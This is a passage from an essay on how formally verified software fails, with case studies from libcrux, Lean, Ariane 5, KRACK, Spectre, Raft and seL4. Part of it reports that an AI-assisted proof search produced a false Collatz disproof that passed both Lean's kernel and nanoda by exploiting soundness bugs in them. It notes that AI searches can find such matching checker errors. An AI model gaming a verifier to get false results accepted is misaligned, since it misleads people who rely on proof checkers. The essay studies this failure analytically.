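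One of the bugs was in hpke-rs, a library for encrypting messages. The encryption needs a different number for every message, and hpke-rs took it from a 32-bit counter. After about 4.3 billion messages, the counter would return to 0 without an error and the numbers would repeat. With one common cipher, repeated numbers let an attacker forge messages.

A week later, Cryspen's chief research scientist replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) that bugs keep turning up in unverified wrappers and platform-specific code, but that nobody had yet found one in libcrux's verified code. He pointed to an older library he had helped develop, parts of which Firefox and Linux use. Its developers generated 135,000 lines of code from verified sources. In nine years they found errors in the specifications twice, while users more often found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified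 connecting code.

Symbolic Software responded the same day with *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which refers to Cryspen as CE Labs. It lists three errors in the specification and proofs for ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key. ML-KEM should withstand attacks by quantum computers.

The first error is a matter of rounding. ML-KEM stores some numbers in a short form of d bits. To expand a short number y, the standard calculates 3329·y / 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program can round a division by N correctly by adding N/2 first and then dropping the remainder, so here it should add half of 2ᵈ. The specification added 1664 instead. That is the right amount for the reverse operation, which divides by 3329, and someone had evidently copied it. For d = 1 and y = 0, the specification gives 1664 / 2 = 832, while the correct result is 0. (Symbolic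 Software says that the two formulas disagree on every input for each d it lists. That isn't true for d = 11, where an input of 0 gives 0 either way.)

The second error was a missing step in the encryption specification. The third was a lemma that certain 12-bit numbers fit into a single bit. The code was correct in all three places.

These errors survived because the build files configured the proof checker to accept the affected modules without checking them, but Cryspen's status table listed those modules as fully verified. Bhargavan had written that every change to the code must pass verification again before anyone merges it, but Symbolic Software found no automated job that enabled the check for the slower modules.

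The code did not match the wrong definition, so a genuine attempt to prove that it did would have failed and exposed the error. No one used this redundancy between code and definition. Symbolic Software therefore goes too far when it argues that even complete proofs would only have shown that the code matched a wrong definition. Bhargavan was right in the narrow sense that none of these three examples showed verified code computing a wrong result, although some of what Cryspen listed as verified had not been verified.

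By June the list had grown to 13 vulnerabilities. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) places nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. One of the nine caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Two others departed from the standard for ML-DSA, a digital signature method. Cryspen fixed both in March, according to an updated post by Symbolic Software (2026). Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but reports that the two projects differ considerably in how they document what their proofs cover and whether they run the proofs automatically.

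Neither side is neutral. Cryspen sells verified software, while Symbolic Software carries out audits and in May presented a competitor to hpke-rs. But anyone can check the rounding error by hand.

### Fuzzing a verified compression program

Lean-zip is a version of the compression library zlib that AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. Its central theorem is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. In April 2026 a blogger had another AI agent, Claude, attack the library (*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes.me). The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation, in case Claude would give up early on code it believed to be bug-free.

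Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, for a total of 105,823,818 runs, and wrote 48 malicious files modeled on known attacks on zlib. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere. A 156-byte ZIP file can trigger either of them.

The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes of memory. It calculates this sum with 64-bit numbers, which start again from 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If a file's stated size is 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum comes out as 23, so the runtime reserves only 23 bytes. It then tries to read far more data into them, which can overwrite other memory. The bug was in every version of Lean 4 up to then, so it also affected programs that had nothing to do with lean-zip.

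The other bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, which used the size stated in a file without checking it. When a file falsely listed a size of several exabytes, the program ran out of memory and crashed. Nobody had proved any theorems about the parser. The blogger had meant to leave only verified code in the test but included the parser by mistake, so even an experienced tester misjudged what the proofs covered.

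Lean is a memory-safe language, so even unverified Lean code should avoid most memory errors, which makes their absence here less impressive. Claude's tools also mainly detect crashes and memory errors, so they provide little evidence about the central theorem, which is about getting the right data back.

*Keel* (2026) offers a fairer comparison. Linux lets users load small programs into its kernel, and Keel is a verified checker for the safety proofs that can accompany them. Its developers fed about 64 million altered proofs to Keel and to BCF's checker, an unverified program that does the same job. Both are written in C, which doesn't protect against memory errors. Keel never crashed, hung or leaked memory. The altered proofs exposed five of the bugs that the developers list in BCF's checker, including two they had found no other way, and some further failures.

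The developers also compared the two checkers step by step. When BCF's checker accepted a step that Keel rejected, either BCF's checker had a bug or the step was valid but outside Keel's specification, and the developers examined each case by hand. Their results call for some caution because they were testing their own product. But both programs received the same inputs, unlike in the comparison of distributed systems.

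### A false proof that Lean accepted

The overflow in Lean's runtime could make a verified program misbehave, but it didn't make Lean accept any false theorems. In July 2026, a bug in Lean's kernel, the part that checks finished proofs, did make it accept a false theorem.

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a disproof he had produced with the help of AI. Lean accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent proof checker written in a different programming language. The disproof was wrong, and *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains how it passed both checkers.

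Lean users can define data types that are nested inside others, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. To process such a definition, the kernel builds an auxiliary type. While building it, the kernel lost any parameters that a type's contents never mention, so it never checked them. An attacker could put an invalid expression in one of these parameters and use it to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows, including that the Collatz conjecture is false.

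Lean's normal interface would have caught the invalid expression, so a program can exploit the bug only by sending the definition directly to the kernel. De Moura, Lean's chief architect, argues that blocking this route would not be enough. An attacker could also tamper with the stored proof files, so the kernel has to withstand bad input by itself.

Nanoda did check the parameters, but it had an unrelated bug that made it skip checking a type's name in another kind of expression. The false proof contained an expression that exploited this bug, in the place the kernel didn't check. Nanoda's developer had fixed the bug a week before Lean's developers learned of theirs, but the false proof passed on a week-old version. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, though he couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

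So two errors matched, which is unlikely according to the redundancy argument. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* had called it unlikely that people would accidentally hit a bug in a proof checker and so believe a false theorem. That still seems right for people trying to prove something true. It is much less reassuring when an AI model tries many proofs until one passes, because such a search can find matching errors that would almost never occur by chance.

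Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short example on July 28, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the report. The Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), urge anyone who has to deal with malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes another such bug from that summer, which Patrick Hulin found with the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. It was less dangerous because only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such a program had easier ways to cheat. A researcher at OpenAI then searched the kernel with an AI specialized in cybersecurity and found more programming mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), from September, reports three soundness bugs found by testing with AI, probably including those from July.

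People disagree about whether a second checker is worth having. Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He thinks that systems like Lean put too much into the kernel. Two days later, de Moura replied, in effect, that the false proof had needed two separate bugs and that nanoda had caught all the mistakes the OpenAI search turned up. This is a reasonable answer, but people found those mistakes by looking for them, and nanoda has still not stopped a false proof that somebody believed.

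Another remedy is to verify the kernel itself, which the lean4lean project is trying to do. Its version of the kernel had the same bug because its developer had copied that part from the original, and the proof did not yet cover that part. De Moura expects that finishing the proof would have revealed the bug.

Nobody has shown that bugs of this kind have done much harm. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes soundness bugs that researchers found by fuzzing commercial tools, which chip designers rely on to approve a design. Its author is still not fully convinced that bugs in verification tools are dangerous in practice. AI-written proofs may need more care. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), written in November after the fixes, still describes Lean's approval as important evidence, but recommends running several tests first if an AI wrote the code.

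## Cases where the specification or its assumptions were wrong

Chapar's proof was valid, but it assumed a network that never repeats a packet. In several better-known cases, a system also broke because a premise was false, although the argument for the system was sound or at least widely accepted. The false premise differed from case to case. People discovered some of them when a user's program crashed or a rocket exploded, while researchers noticed others first.

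### Binary search in a very long list

Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part of the list where the entry could be. The program stores the first and last positions of that part as "low" and "high" and looks at the entry midway between them. If that entry is too small, the search continues in the upper half, and if it is too large, in the lower half.

Jon Bentley proved a version of this program correct in his textbook *Programming Pearls* (1986) and then tested it. Two decades later, Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that Bentley's program had a bug, and that his own version in Java's standard library had the same one. The faulty line is

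mid = (low + high) / 2

Bentley's argument took for granted that this line computes the average, rounded down. That is true of whole numbers in mathematics. But the numbers in Java's version have 32 bits and can't exceed 2³¹ − 1, which is 2,147,483,647. When a sum goes slightly beyond that, the computer in effect subtracts 2³², or 4,294,967,296. Suppose a program searches the part of a list between positions 1,200,000,000 and 1,500,000,000:

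- The true sum is 2,700,000,000.
- The computer stores 2,700,000,000 − 4,294,967,296 = −1,594,967,296.
- Half of that is −797,483,648, so the program looks for an entry at a negative position.

When the sum of low and high overflows, Java stops with an error, and in C the results are unpredictable. As a search of a whole list closes in on the end, low and high both approach the list's length, so their sum can be almost twice that length. A list of slightly more than 2³⁰ entries, or about 1.07 billion, is therefore long enough to cause the overflow.

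Nobody had lists that long in the 1980s, but by 2006 they were common at Google. The bug had been in Java for about nine years when it broke someone's program and Sun, the company behind Java, received a report. One repair is to compute low + (high − low) / 2. In the example this gives 1,200,000,000 + 150,000,000 = 1,350,000,000, and no intermediate result is too large. Bloch's first repair for C and C++ was also faulty because it could still overflow a signed integer, and the C standard doesn't define what happens when one overflows. A Nokia engineer pointed this out, and Bloch corrected the article in 2008.

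A proof about 32-bit arithmetic would have failed at the faulty line, because the sum can overflow. Better formal methods can therefore close this particular gap, once people know to model the size of the numbers.

### Ariane 5's inherited software

Ariane 5, a European rocket, veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight, on June 4, 1996. Nobody had formally proved its software correct, but engineers had analyzed which calculations could go wrong. Their reasoning was sound for an earlier rocket but not for Ariane 5.

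The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. Its software, which came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal speed. BTW Media explains that the program converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767.

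The engineers knew that such conversions could fail. They identified seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% and believed that these three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. According to lecture slides by Easterbrook (2005), the analysis for Ariane 4 had found that an overflow was physically impossible. But Ariane 5 had a different trajectory and reached much higher horizontal speeds early in its flight.

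When the conversion failed, the reference system shut down its processor, as its specification required. This rule made sense for random hardware faults, since a healthy backup could take over. But the backup ran the same software on the same data, and the two failed about one data cycle apart. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the reference system as flight data and swung the nozzles as far as they would go.

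The function that caused the failure had no use on Ariane 5 after liftoff. On Ariane 4 it kept running for a while so that the launch team could quickly resume an interrupted countdown, as they did once, in 1989. The engineers kept it in Ariane 5 because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

A ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the problem. According to the Inquiry Board, the main reason nobody ran one was that the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the reference system's specification. Simulations of complete flights didn't expose the problem either, because they used software in place of the two reference units. After the explosion, investigators recovered both units and found the cause from data in the units' memory.

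A proof might not have saved the rocket. To prove that the conversion is safe, someone has to write down the largest value the horizontal bias can take. The Board thought that declaring such limits should be mandatory, and that it would have revealed the conflict with the new trajectory. But a proof that used Ariane 4's limit would have been valid, and the partners could have reused it along with the code. Someone would still have had to check the limit against the new trajectory, though writing it down would have made that much easier.

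### An insider attacks the Needham-Schroeder protocol

Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol in 1978 that lets two people on a network confirm each other's identity. It relies on public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message for Alice but only Alice can read it. Leaving out the steps for obtaining the keys, it has three messages:

1. Alice sends Bob her name and a fresh random number, encrypted for Bob.
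2. Bob returns Alice's number with a random number of his own, encrypted for Alice.
3. Alice returns Bob's number, encrypted for Bob.

Since only Bob can read the first message, Alice concludes from the second that she is talking to Bob. Bob draws the matching conclusion from the third. Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, showed how this reasoning fails if Alice ever contacts someone dishonest, here Charlie:

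1. Alice starts an ordinary session with Charlie and sends him her name and random number.
2. Charlie decrypts them, encrypts them again for Bob, and sends them on in Alice's name.
3. Bob answers with both random numbers, encrypted for Alice. Charlie can't read this, but he passes it to Alice as his own reply.
4. Alice finds her number in the reply, as she expected, and sends Bob's number back to Charlie.
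5. Charlie forwards Bob's number to Bob, who now believes that Alice has set up a session with him.

If Bob is a bank, Charlie can then request a transfer of £1,000 from Alice's account to his own. Adding Bob's name to his reply fixes the flaw, because Alice would notice that the message comes from Bob when she was expecting one from Charlie.

People disagree about what was wrong. Needham recalled in *Keynote Address* (2000) that the inventors had explicitly assumed honest participants in a "thoroughly wicked" environment. Anderson and Bond likewise observe that the inventors claimed only to protect honest insiders from dishonest outsiders. On this view, the protocol met its original goal but was later expected to protect against dishonest insiders too. But Lowe, in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, calls an earlier published proof of the protocol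 incorrect. He apparently means a proof in BAN logic, a system for reasoning about such protocols that Needham helped create. Paulson explains in *The Descent of BAN* that BAN logic assumed a protocol would not give secrets away. In Lowe's attack, Alice gives Bob's secret number to Charlie, so it seems fairest to say that this assumption was the error. Either way, a user who had read only that the protocol was proved secure would have been misled.

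Paulson gives another example where even the facts are unclear. In a protocol for signing contracts, a trusted third party keeps evidence that both sides took part. Alice can cheat Bob if she waits until the third party has erased its records of an earlier session. This attack is possible only in a model that limits the third party's storage. A real third party would probably keep old records offline, so whether the attack works depends on how the third party settles disputes, which the protocol's description doesn't cover.

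Lowe's method is at least as important as the attack. Lowe modelled Alice, Bob and an intruder in FDR, a program that checks whether a system can do anything its specification forbids. The intruder could intercept, replay and invent messages, and could take part as an ordinary user. The specification allowed Bob to finish a session with Alice only if she had begun one with him. FDR produced the attack as a sequence of steps that broke this rule. It found no attack on a small system running the repaired protocol, and Lowe proved by hand that if a larger system could be attacked, the small one could be too.

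Formal analysis revealed the gap 17 years after publication. Earlier formal analysis had missed it because it used a model with different assumptions about who could misbehave.

### KRACK: installing the same key twice

The WPA2 protocol encrypts traffic on most Wi-Fi networks. In 2005, researchers published proofs about its four-way handshake, in which a device and an access point agree on a fresh encryption key. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke WPA2 with what they called a key reinstallation attack, or KRACK, which did not contradict those proofs.

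*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) explains the steps. After the third message of the handshake, the device installs the key, sets a packet counter to 0, and sends a confirmation. The counter goes up with every packet so that the device never encrypts two packets with the same key and counter value. If the confirmation gets lost, the access point sends the third message again, and the device reinstalls the same key and resets the counter to 0. An attacker within radio range can cause this by blocking the confirmation.

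Repeating the counter is dangerous because the same key and counter always generate the same string of bits. The device encrypts a message by adding this string to it bit by bit, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. If the string is 0110, the message 1010 becomes 1100. An attacker who can guess that message, perhaps because it is a standard greeting, adds 1010 to 1100 and recovers 0110. If the device uses the string again and sends 0011, the attacker adds 0110 and reads the new message, 0101, without learning the key.

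The 2005 proofs showed that the key remains secret and that both sides are who they claim to be. Both statements were still true, but the proofs didn't cover when or how often a device installs the key. IronFleet similarly lacked a guarantee about duplicate requests, but the omission in the Wi-Fi proofs exposed nearly every Wi-Fi device. Some Linux and Android devices were even more vulnerable because they followed the Wi-Fi standard's suggestion to erase the key from memory after installing it. When they installed the key a second time, they installed one made up entirely of zeros.

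Vanhoef discovered the problem while putting off work on another paper. He was looking at code he had read many times, noticed the function that installs the key, and wondered what would happen if the program called it twice. No user had reported a failure, although a lost radio message could make the program reinstall the key without any attacker.

WPA2 had to be repaired twice. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures supported only by informal arguments, and the standards body adopted slightly different ones. In 2018, the same two researchers bypassed both sets. Cremers and colleagues then built the first model of WPA2 detailed enough to reproduce the attacks, and proved that certain later countermeasures prevent them in that model. The work took about one person-year, much of it spent understanding a standard of more than 3,000 pages. I would not call this a simple win for either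 method, because neither the original proofs nor more than a decade of use revealed the attack, and the first informal patch also failed.

In *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, the verification company Galois defends the 2005 proofs, arguing that a proof rules out flaws in a well-defined area and so helps others decide where to look next. This is a sensible way to use a proof, but it requires people to read the theorem closely, and Galois admits that researchers are tempted to summarize their results as "we have proved this protocol secure".

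### Spectre: a processor that leaves traces

KRACK depended on a step that the proofs left out, and the Spectre attacks depended on how long operations take, which almost every model of a processor leaves out.

Suppose a program reads entry x of a list only after checking that x is less than 10. In the usual model of a processor, it is easy to prove that the program never reads beyond the list. But real processors often predict the outcome of a check and continue before it finishes, then discard the results if the prediction was wrong. An attacker can supply many valid values of x, so that the processor predicts the next one will be valid too, and then supply 5,000. Before the check finishes, the processor reads whatever is at that place in memory, say a secret byte with the value 83, and uses it to choose which entry of a second list to load.

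The processor then detects the mistake and discards both results, but entry 83 of the second list is still in the cache, a small, fast memory close to the processor. The attacker reads all 256 entries and times each read. Entry 83 arrives much faster than the others, so the attacker learns the secret.

The false premise is that discarded instructions leave no trace. This is true of the values a program can read directly, which most software proofs describe, but not of timing. Several researchers, including Jann Horn at Google and Paul Kocher, discovered the problem independently and published it in January 2018, more than 20 years after mainstream processors began to work this way.

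The omission was already known. The seL4 team, for instance, proved in 2013 that its kernel keeps separate programs from learning each other's data, and expressly excluded timing from the result. Cryptographers had known for decades that timing can leak secrets. But listing an exclusion doesn't show how much damage it will allow. People were still surprised by how much an attacker could read, and by the fact that correct programs were vulnerable even on processors that behaved as their official manuals specified.

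### Raft: a proved design in unproved programs

Raft is a protocol that keeps copies of data on several computers in agreement. It is one of the most formally studied protocols. Its design has a written proof, a machine-checked proof, and a TLA+ specification that people have run through a model checker. Many groups have implemented it from its published instructions.

TW Lim, Marco Primi and Rohan Padhye of Antithesis, a company that sells testing tools, reported in 2026 that they had found bugs in every Raft implementation they tested. They name HashiCorp Raft, Aeron Cluster, OpenRaft and MicroRaft. In their test, a client sends random data to three computers while the test system disturbs the network. Each computer combines everything it has received into a short checksum, and the checksums should match after the same number of commands. In one run, the checksums matched for 243 commands,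 and then one computer applied a different 244th command from the other two.

They describe three bugs in HashiCorp Raft in detail. The worst one involves Raft's "terms", which are numbered periods with at most one leader each. The published design assumes that each computer finishes one operation before it starts another. HashiCorp's programmers made an exception for heartbeats, the short messages with which a leader shows that it is still active, and let a separate thread handle them immediately. This allows the following sequence:

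1. Computer A is the leader for term 7 and starts to record a new command.
2. Computer B has already won the election for term 8, and its heartbeat reaches A at this moment.
3. The separate thread changes A's term number from 7 to 8.
4. A finishes recording its command and labels it with term 8, although B is the leader for that term.

A and B can now send different commands with the same position and term number. The other computers use these two numbers to detect conflicts, so they miss this one, and the copies diverge.

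The other two bugs were in parts that the TLA+ specification never covered. One, in a feature for handing leadership to another computer, can leave a later leader unable to accept commands. The other was in the procedure for sending a complete copy of the data to a computer that has fallen behind. The published instructions require that computer to discard its old log in certain cases, but HashiCorp's program didn't discard it. The computer could then reject every update and keep receiving complete copies forever.

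Lim concludes that formal methods alone can't ensure that software works, because somebody still has to program the design. This is true of proofs of designs, but less so of proofs of code. An attempt to prove that HashiCorp's program refines the Raft design would have failed at the heartbeat thread. Verdi's developers did prove a Raft implementation correct, and testers found no protocol bugs in it. Antithesis has an obvious interest in concluding that people need more testing, and it had published details for only one of the implementations. But anyone can follow the sequence above, and the company sent its bug reports to the developers.

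### TLS 1.3: attacks before release

The problems described so far all came to light after the system had been published or deployed. The best exception to this pattern is TLS 1.3, a version of the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. Earlier versions had gone through repeated cycles of release, attack and repair. For version 1.3, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the standard, published drafts from 2014 onward and encouraged researchers to analyze them before it released the final version in August 2018. Cremers and colleagues describe the design as relatively easy to analyze, unlike that of WPA2.

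In 2016, a team that included Cas Cremers modeled a draft of TLS 1.3 with Tamarin, the proof tool that he and others later used on WPA2. When the team added a proposed feature that would let a client prove its identity late in a resumed connection, they found an attack. If Alice connected to a dishonest server, that server could pose as Alice to an honest one, much as Charlie does in Lowe's attack. This was possible because Alice's signature didn't cover enough information to tie it to one connection. The working group confirmed the problem, and signatures in the final standard cover more information. The designers could still change the protocol freely because it was a draft, whereas a repair to WPA2 had to reach devices all over the world.

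The analysis still missed an attack that Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron described in 2019 and named "Selfie". It affects pairs of devices that have agreed on a secret key in advance and use it in place of certificates. Each device is set up to assume that any other party with the key must be its partner. Suppose Alice asks Bob to store a backup, and Alice's device also accepts connections under the same key. An attacker sends Alice's messages back to her. Her device answers correctly because it has the key, so she connects to herself while believing that she is talking to Bob. She might then delete her original files because "Bob" has confirmed the backup.

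The attacker learns no secrets, but Alice can be wrong about whom she is talking to, which the protocol was supposed to prevent. Earlier proofs had in effect left out the case where a device uses one key as both client and server. The gap is narrow and does not affect ordinary web browsing, which relies on certificates. Users can avoid the problem by assigning each key one fixed client and one fixed server.

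Selfie is a little discouraging because the remedy was already known. Lowe had linked the 1995 repair to a published design rule that a message should name a participant whose identity matters to the message's meaning. Selfie works because TLS 1.3 doesn't require this in every message. Even so, the standard is good evidence that work done in advance is worthwhile. Analysts found a serious flaw while it was easy to fix, and what they are known to have missed in this mode affects few users.

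### How common such errors are

Only two of these problems, the binary-search bug and the Ariane 5 overflow, came to light because something failed in normal use. Researchers found the others by looking for them. That ratio means little, and these cases are a poor basis for estimating how often specifications are wrong. They are famous because something went wrong in an interesting way, and a protocol whose assumptions hold for 30 years rarely gets that kind of attention.

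Calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how many systems were proved or carefully analyzed. If seven had a false premise, that would be 35% of 20 systems but only 0.35% of 2,000. Nobody has a complete list of these systems or knows how many have false premises that haven't been found yet.

Studies that collect every error in a project are more useful. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) examined errors that testers found in the software of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft during integration and system testing. Of these, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo were safety-related, meaning their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. The most common causes were differences between the written requirements and what the spacecraft needed, and misunderstandings about how the software connects with the rest of the system. Simple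 coding slips were rare by then, partly because earlier tests of single components had removed many of them. The testers found all these errors before they could do harm in flight, so the study shows that requirements are often wrong at first and that people can correct many of them in advance.

The UK's Health and Safety Executive looked at failures that did happen. Its guide *Out of Control*, first published in 1995, classified 34 incidents with industrial control systems by their primary cause:

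| Stage at which the primary cause arose | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Specification | 44.1% |
| Design and implementation | 14.7% |
| Installation and commissioning | 5.9% |
| Operation and maintenance | 14.7% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20.6% |

The first figure is the share of incidents caused by the specification, 15 out of 34, though people often quote it as the chance that a specification is wrong. The sample can't show that chance because it contains only systems that failed. If the incidents came from 1,000 systems, then 1.5% of the systems had an incident caused by the specification, and if they came from 100,000, only 0.015% did. The sample is also small, and not all the incidents involved software.

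Shares like these can also mislead when people apply them to verified software. If a project had 100 errors, 44 of them in the specification, a proof that removed the other 56 would raise the specification's share from 44% to 100% without adding any specification errors. So if nearly all the known failures of verified systems come from specifications and assumptions, that is partly a sign that the proofs worked.

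More recent evidence is thin. Prokop (2023), NASA's technical fellow for software, found very little literature on how software fails in real-time flight systems. In her own review of historical failures, she attributed about 40% to missing code, which often means nobody had foreseen a situation the software would have to handle. *It's the Specification, Stupid!*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, asserts that errors are at least as common in specifications as in programs, but gives no count.

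Some missing requirements may not have been mistakes. In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski studied changes to the software requirements of seven spacecraft after problems in flight. They were surprised to find that the earlier requirements had rarely been incorrect. Most changes added requirements for rare events or for hardware that had failed or reached its limits. Their related article, *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (2004), argues that engineers of complex systems keep discovering requirements during and after deployment. Engineers could send new software to these spacecraft because, unlike Ariane 5, they had survived the problem.

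## How verified and unverified software held up in use

Famous failures and deliberate stress tests show what can go wrong with verified software. There is less evidence about how often it goes wrong for the people who rely on it. That evidence covers a kernel, some trains, Intel's processors and a few military vehicles, and most of it comes from the people who built them.

### seL4 since 2009

The seL4 project says that nobody has found an implementation bug (in its terms, a functional-correctness defect) in the kernel's roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since the team completed the proof in 2009. It also knows of no case in which verified code let a program change data without permission, a failure that a later proof rules out.

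The code outside the proof did less well. Developers found defects in mature but unverified configurations of the kernel, including the multicore one. Even in the verified configurations, they found small defects in everything the proof takes for granted: the assumptions about the hardware and the compiler, and the boot code.

*How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (Hoare, 1996) cites crude estimates that professional programs reach the customer with one to ten errors per thousand lines, which would be 10 to 100 errors in a program of seL4's size. The seL4 programmers were unusually careful, so their own unverified code is a fairer comparison. The project reports that this code has some defects, but fewer than ordinary software.

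The count of zero can't include specification gaps, though, and the developers still test verified code partly to find them. The record does show that the proof's tools and assumptions held up for the verified code, which is useful to know given the problems with IronFleet's build program and Lean's kernel.

The project is also reporting on its own software, and 15 years of use could mean anywhere from a hundred devices to a hundred million. Andronick (2019) mentions a growing number of applications around the world but gives no figure. But the source code is public, and anyone who found a bug in the verified part would have strong reason to announce it.

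### Paris trains and Intel's arithmetic

Line 14 of the Paris Métro has run without drivers since it opened in October 1998, and it carries hundreds of thousands of passengers a day. Its builder, Matra Transport, developed the safety-critical software with the B method, in which engineers start from an abstract specification and refine it in proved steps until a tool can translate the result into ordinary code, in this case about 86,000 lines of Ada. The developers reported that they found no bugs in that code, either in testing after the proof or in the first years of service. Other railway builders followed. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) lists a shuttle at Roissy airport whose software, also developed with B, has 158,000 lines.

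Intel turned to proof after an expensive mistake. In 1994, users discovered that its Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. It gave about 1.33374 for 4,195,835 / 3,145,727 instead of about 1.33382. The processor looked up digits of the result in a table, and five entries that should have contained 2 contained 0. Intel estimated that a typical spreadsheet user would hit the error once every 27,000 years. IBM used different assumptions about what people calculate and estimated once every 24 days. Intel set aside $475 million, largely to replace the chips.

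Intel then began proving its arithmetic circuits correct, and by 2009 proof had replaced most of the simulated testing of the part of its Core i7 processor that does calculations. No division error on the scale of the 1994 one has come to light since, across a very large number of processors. However, Intel still publishes lists of known errors in its chips. The chips were also vulnerable to Spectre, because a proof that division is correct does not cover what data stays in the cache.

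### Six weeks with the source code

The best record of verified software under attack comes from HACMS, a program of the US defense research agency DARPA. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how HACMS hired professional attackers, the "Red Team", and gave them six weeks with several vehicles, along with the vehicles' documentation and source code.

The Red Team found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. It could connect to a small quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and take over. Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of what they call high-assurance code. They proved that it was free of memory errors and that it would drop any message that was malformed or came from an unauthenticated sender. The Red Team got another six weeks and the new source code, but failed to break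 in.

The before-and-after comparison doesn't isolate the effect of proof, because the researchers made other changes too. The original quadcopter had almost no security. They added authentication, installed a better processor and rewrote much of the software in a new language that prevents memory errors. Authentication without any proofs might have stopped the original attack. The proofs added assurance that an attacker couldn't get around the authentication with a malformed message or a memory error, and six weeks of failed attempts by professionals are decent evidence that this was true. The test excluded attacks on the hardware and any attack that required touching the quadcopter. Jamming could still cut the quadcopter off from its operator.

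The program's other aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough for two people. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by seL4's developers, the Red Team had compromised the helicopter in 2013 thoroughly enough to be able to crash it. In February 2017 the rebuilt helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attack took over some subsystems but did not affect the flight.

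Most of the software on board was not verified. In the quadcopter's version of the design, the camera software runs inside a copy of Linux, which the designers assume an attacker may control. seL4 isolates Linux from everything else, except that Linux can reach the flight computer through one small component that checks whether commands are authentic. To interfere with the flight, an attacker inside Linux has to break either that component or seL4. The designers assume that the component and its cryptography are sound, and the protection depends on both.

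### Hoare's question

Almost all the software people depend on has never been proved correct, and most of it works well enough. This puzzled Hoare, who had spent much of his career on proof. In the 1970s it seemed reasonable to predict that unreliable components would keep programs small, but by 1996 telephone exchanges ran on tens of millions of lines of code and received thousands of updates a year. One analysis attributed several thousand deaths to people's dependence on computers, but only about ten of them to software errors, mostly wrong radiation doses for cancer patients.

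Much of Hoare's answer was ordinary engineering discipline. Experienced colleagues review a design before anyone programs it, and can send it back. Testing helps partly by checking the programmers' methods. If code keeps failing its tests, a manager can find out what the team is doing wrong and change it. Hoare also gave some credit to research on proof, which had helped establish habits such as declaring what type of value each variable may hold.

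Another part was defensive design, in which programmers reserve more memory than they expect to need, handle cases they believe to be impossible, and ignore implausible messages. Some systems also run audit programs that look for suspicious entries in the main tables and reset them to safe values. Hoare reports that these audits lengthened the average time between crashes of an embedded system from hours to months. They suit a telephone exchange, where nobody notices an occasional lost record, but he would not have recommended them for air traffic control.

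The last part was gradual correction. When programmers fix the bugs that users report, the rate of new reports falls quickly and then levels off. Hoare compared bugs to two kinds of mosquito, one that bites immediately and a much more numerous one that hardly ever bites. People use even general-purpose programs in very repetitive ways, so early use exposes most of the errors they are likely to meet. In a large system where the rate has leveled off, a newly reported error may depend on circumstances that won't recur for 5,000 years. If users still report 100 such errors a year, the system must contain about 100 × 5,000 = 500,000 of them. Fixing 100 a year would take 1,000 years to remove a fifth. Hoare concluded that past a certain stage it is better to leave such errors alone.

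These numbers are illustrative, and Hoare called the two populations of bugs a conjecture that somebody should test. But the puzzle remained two decades later, when *Software quality* (Cook, 2018) observed that systems had become far larger while formal methods were still uncommon.

### When an attacker chooses the input

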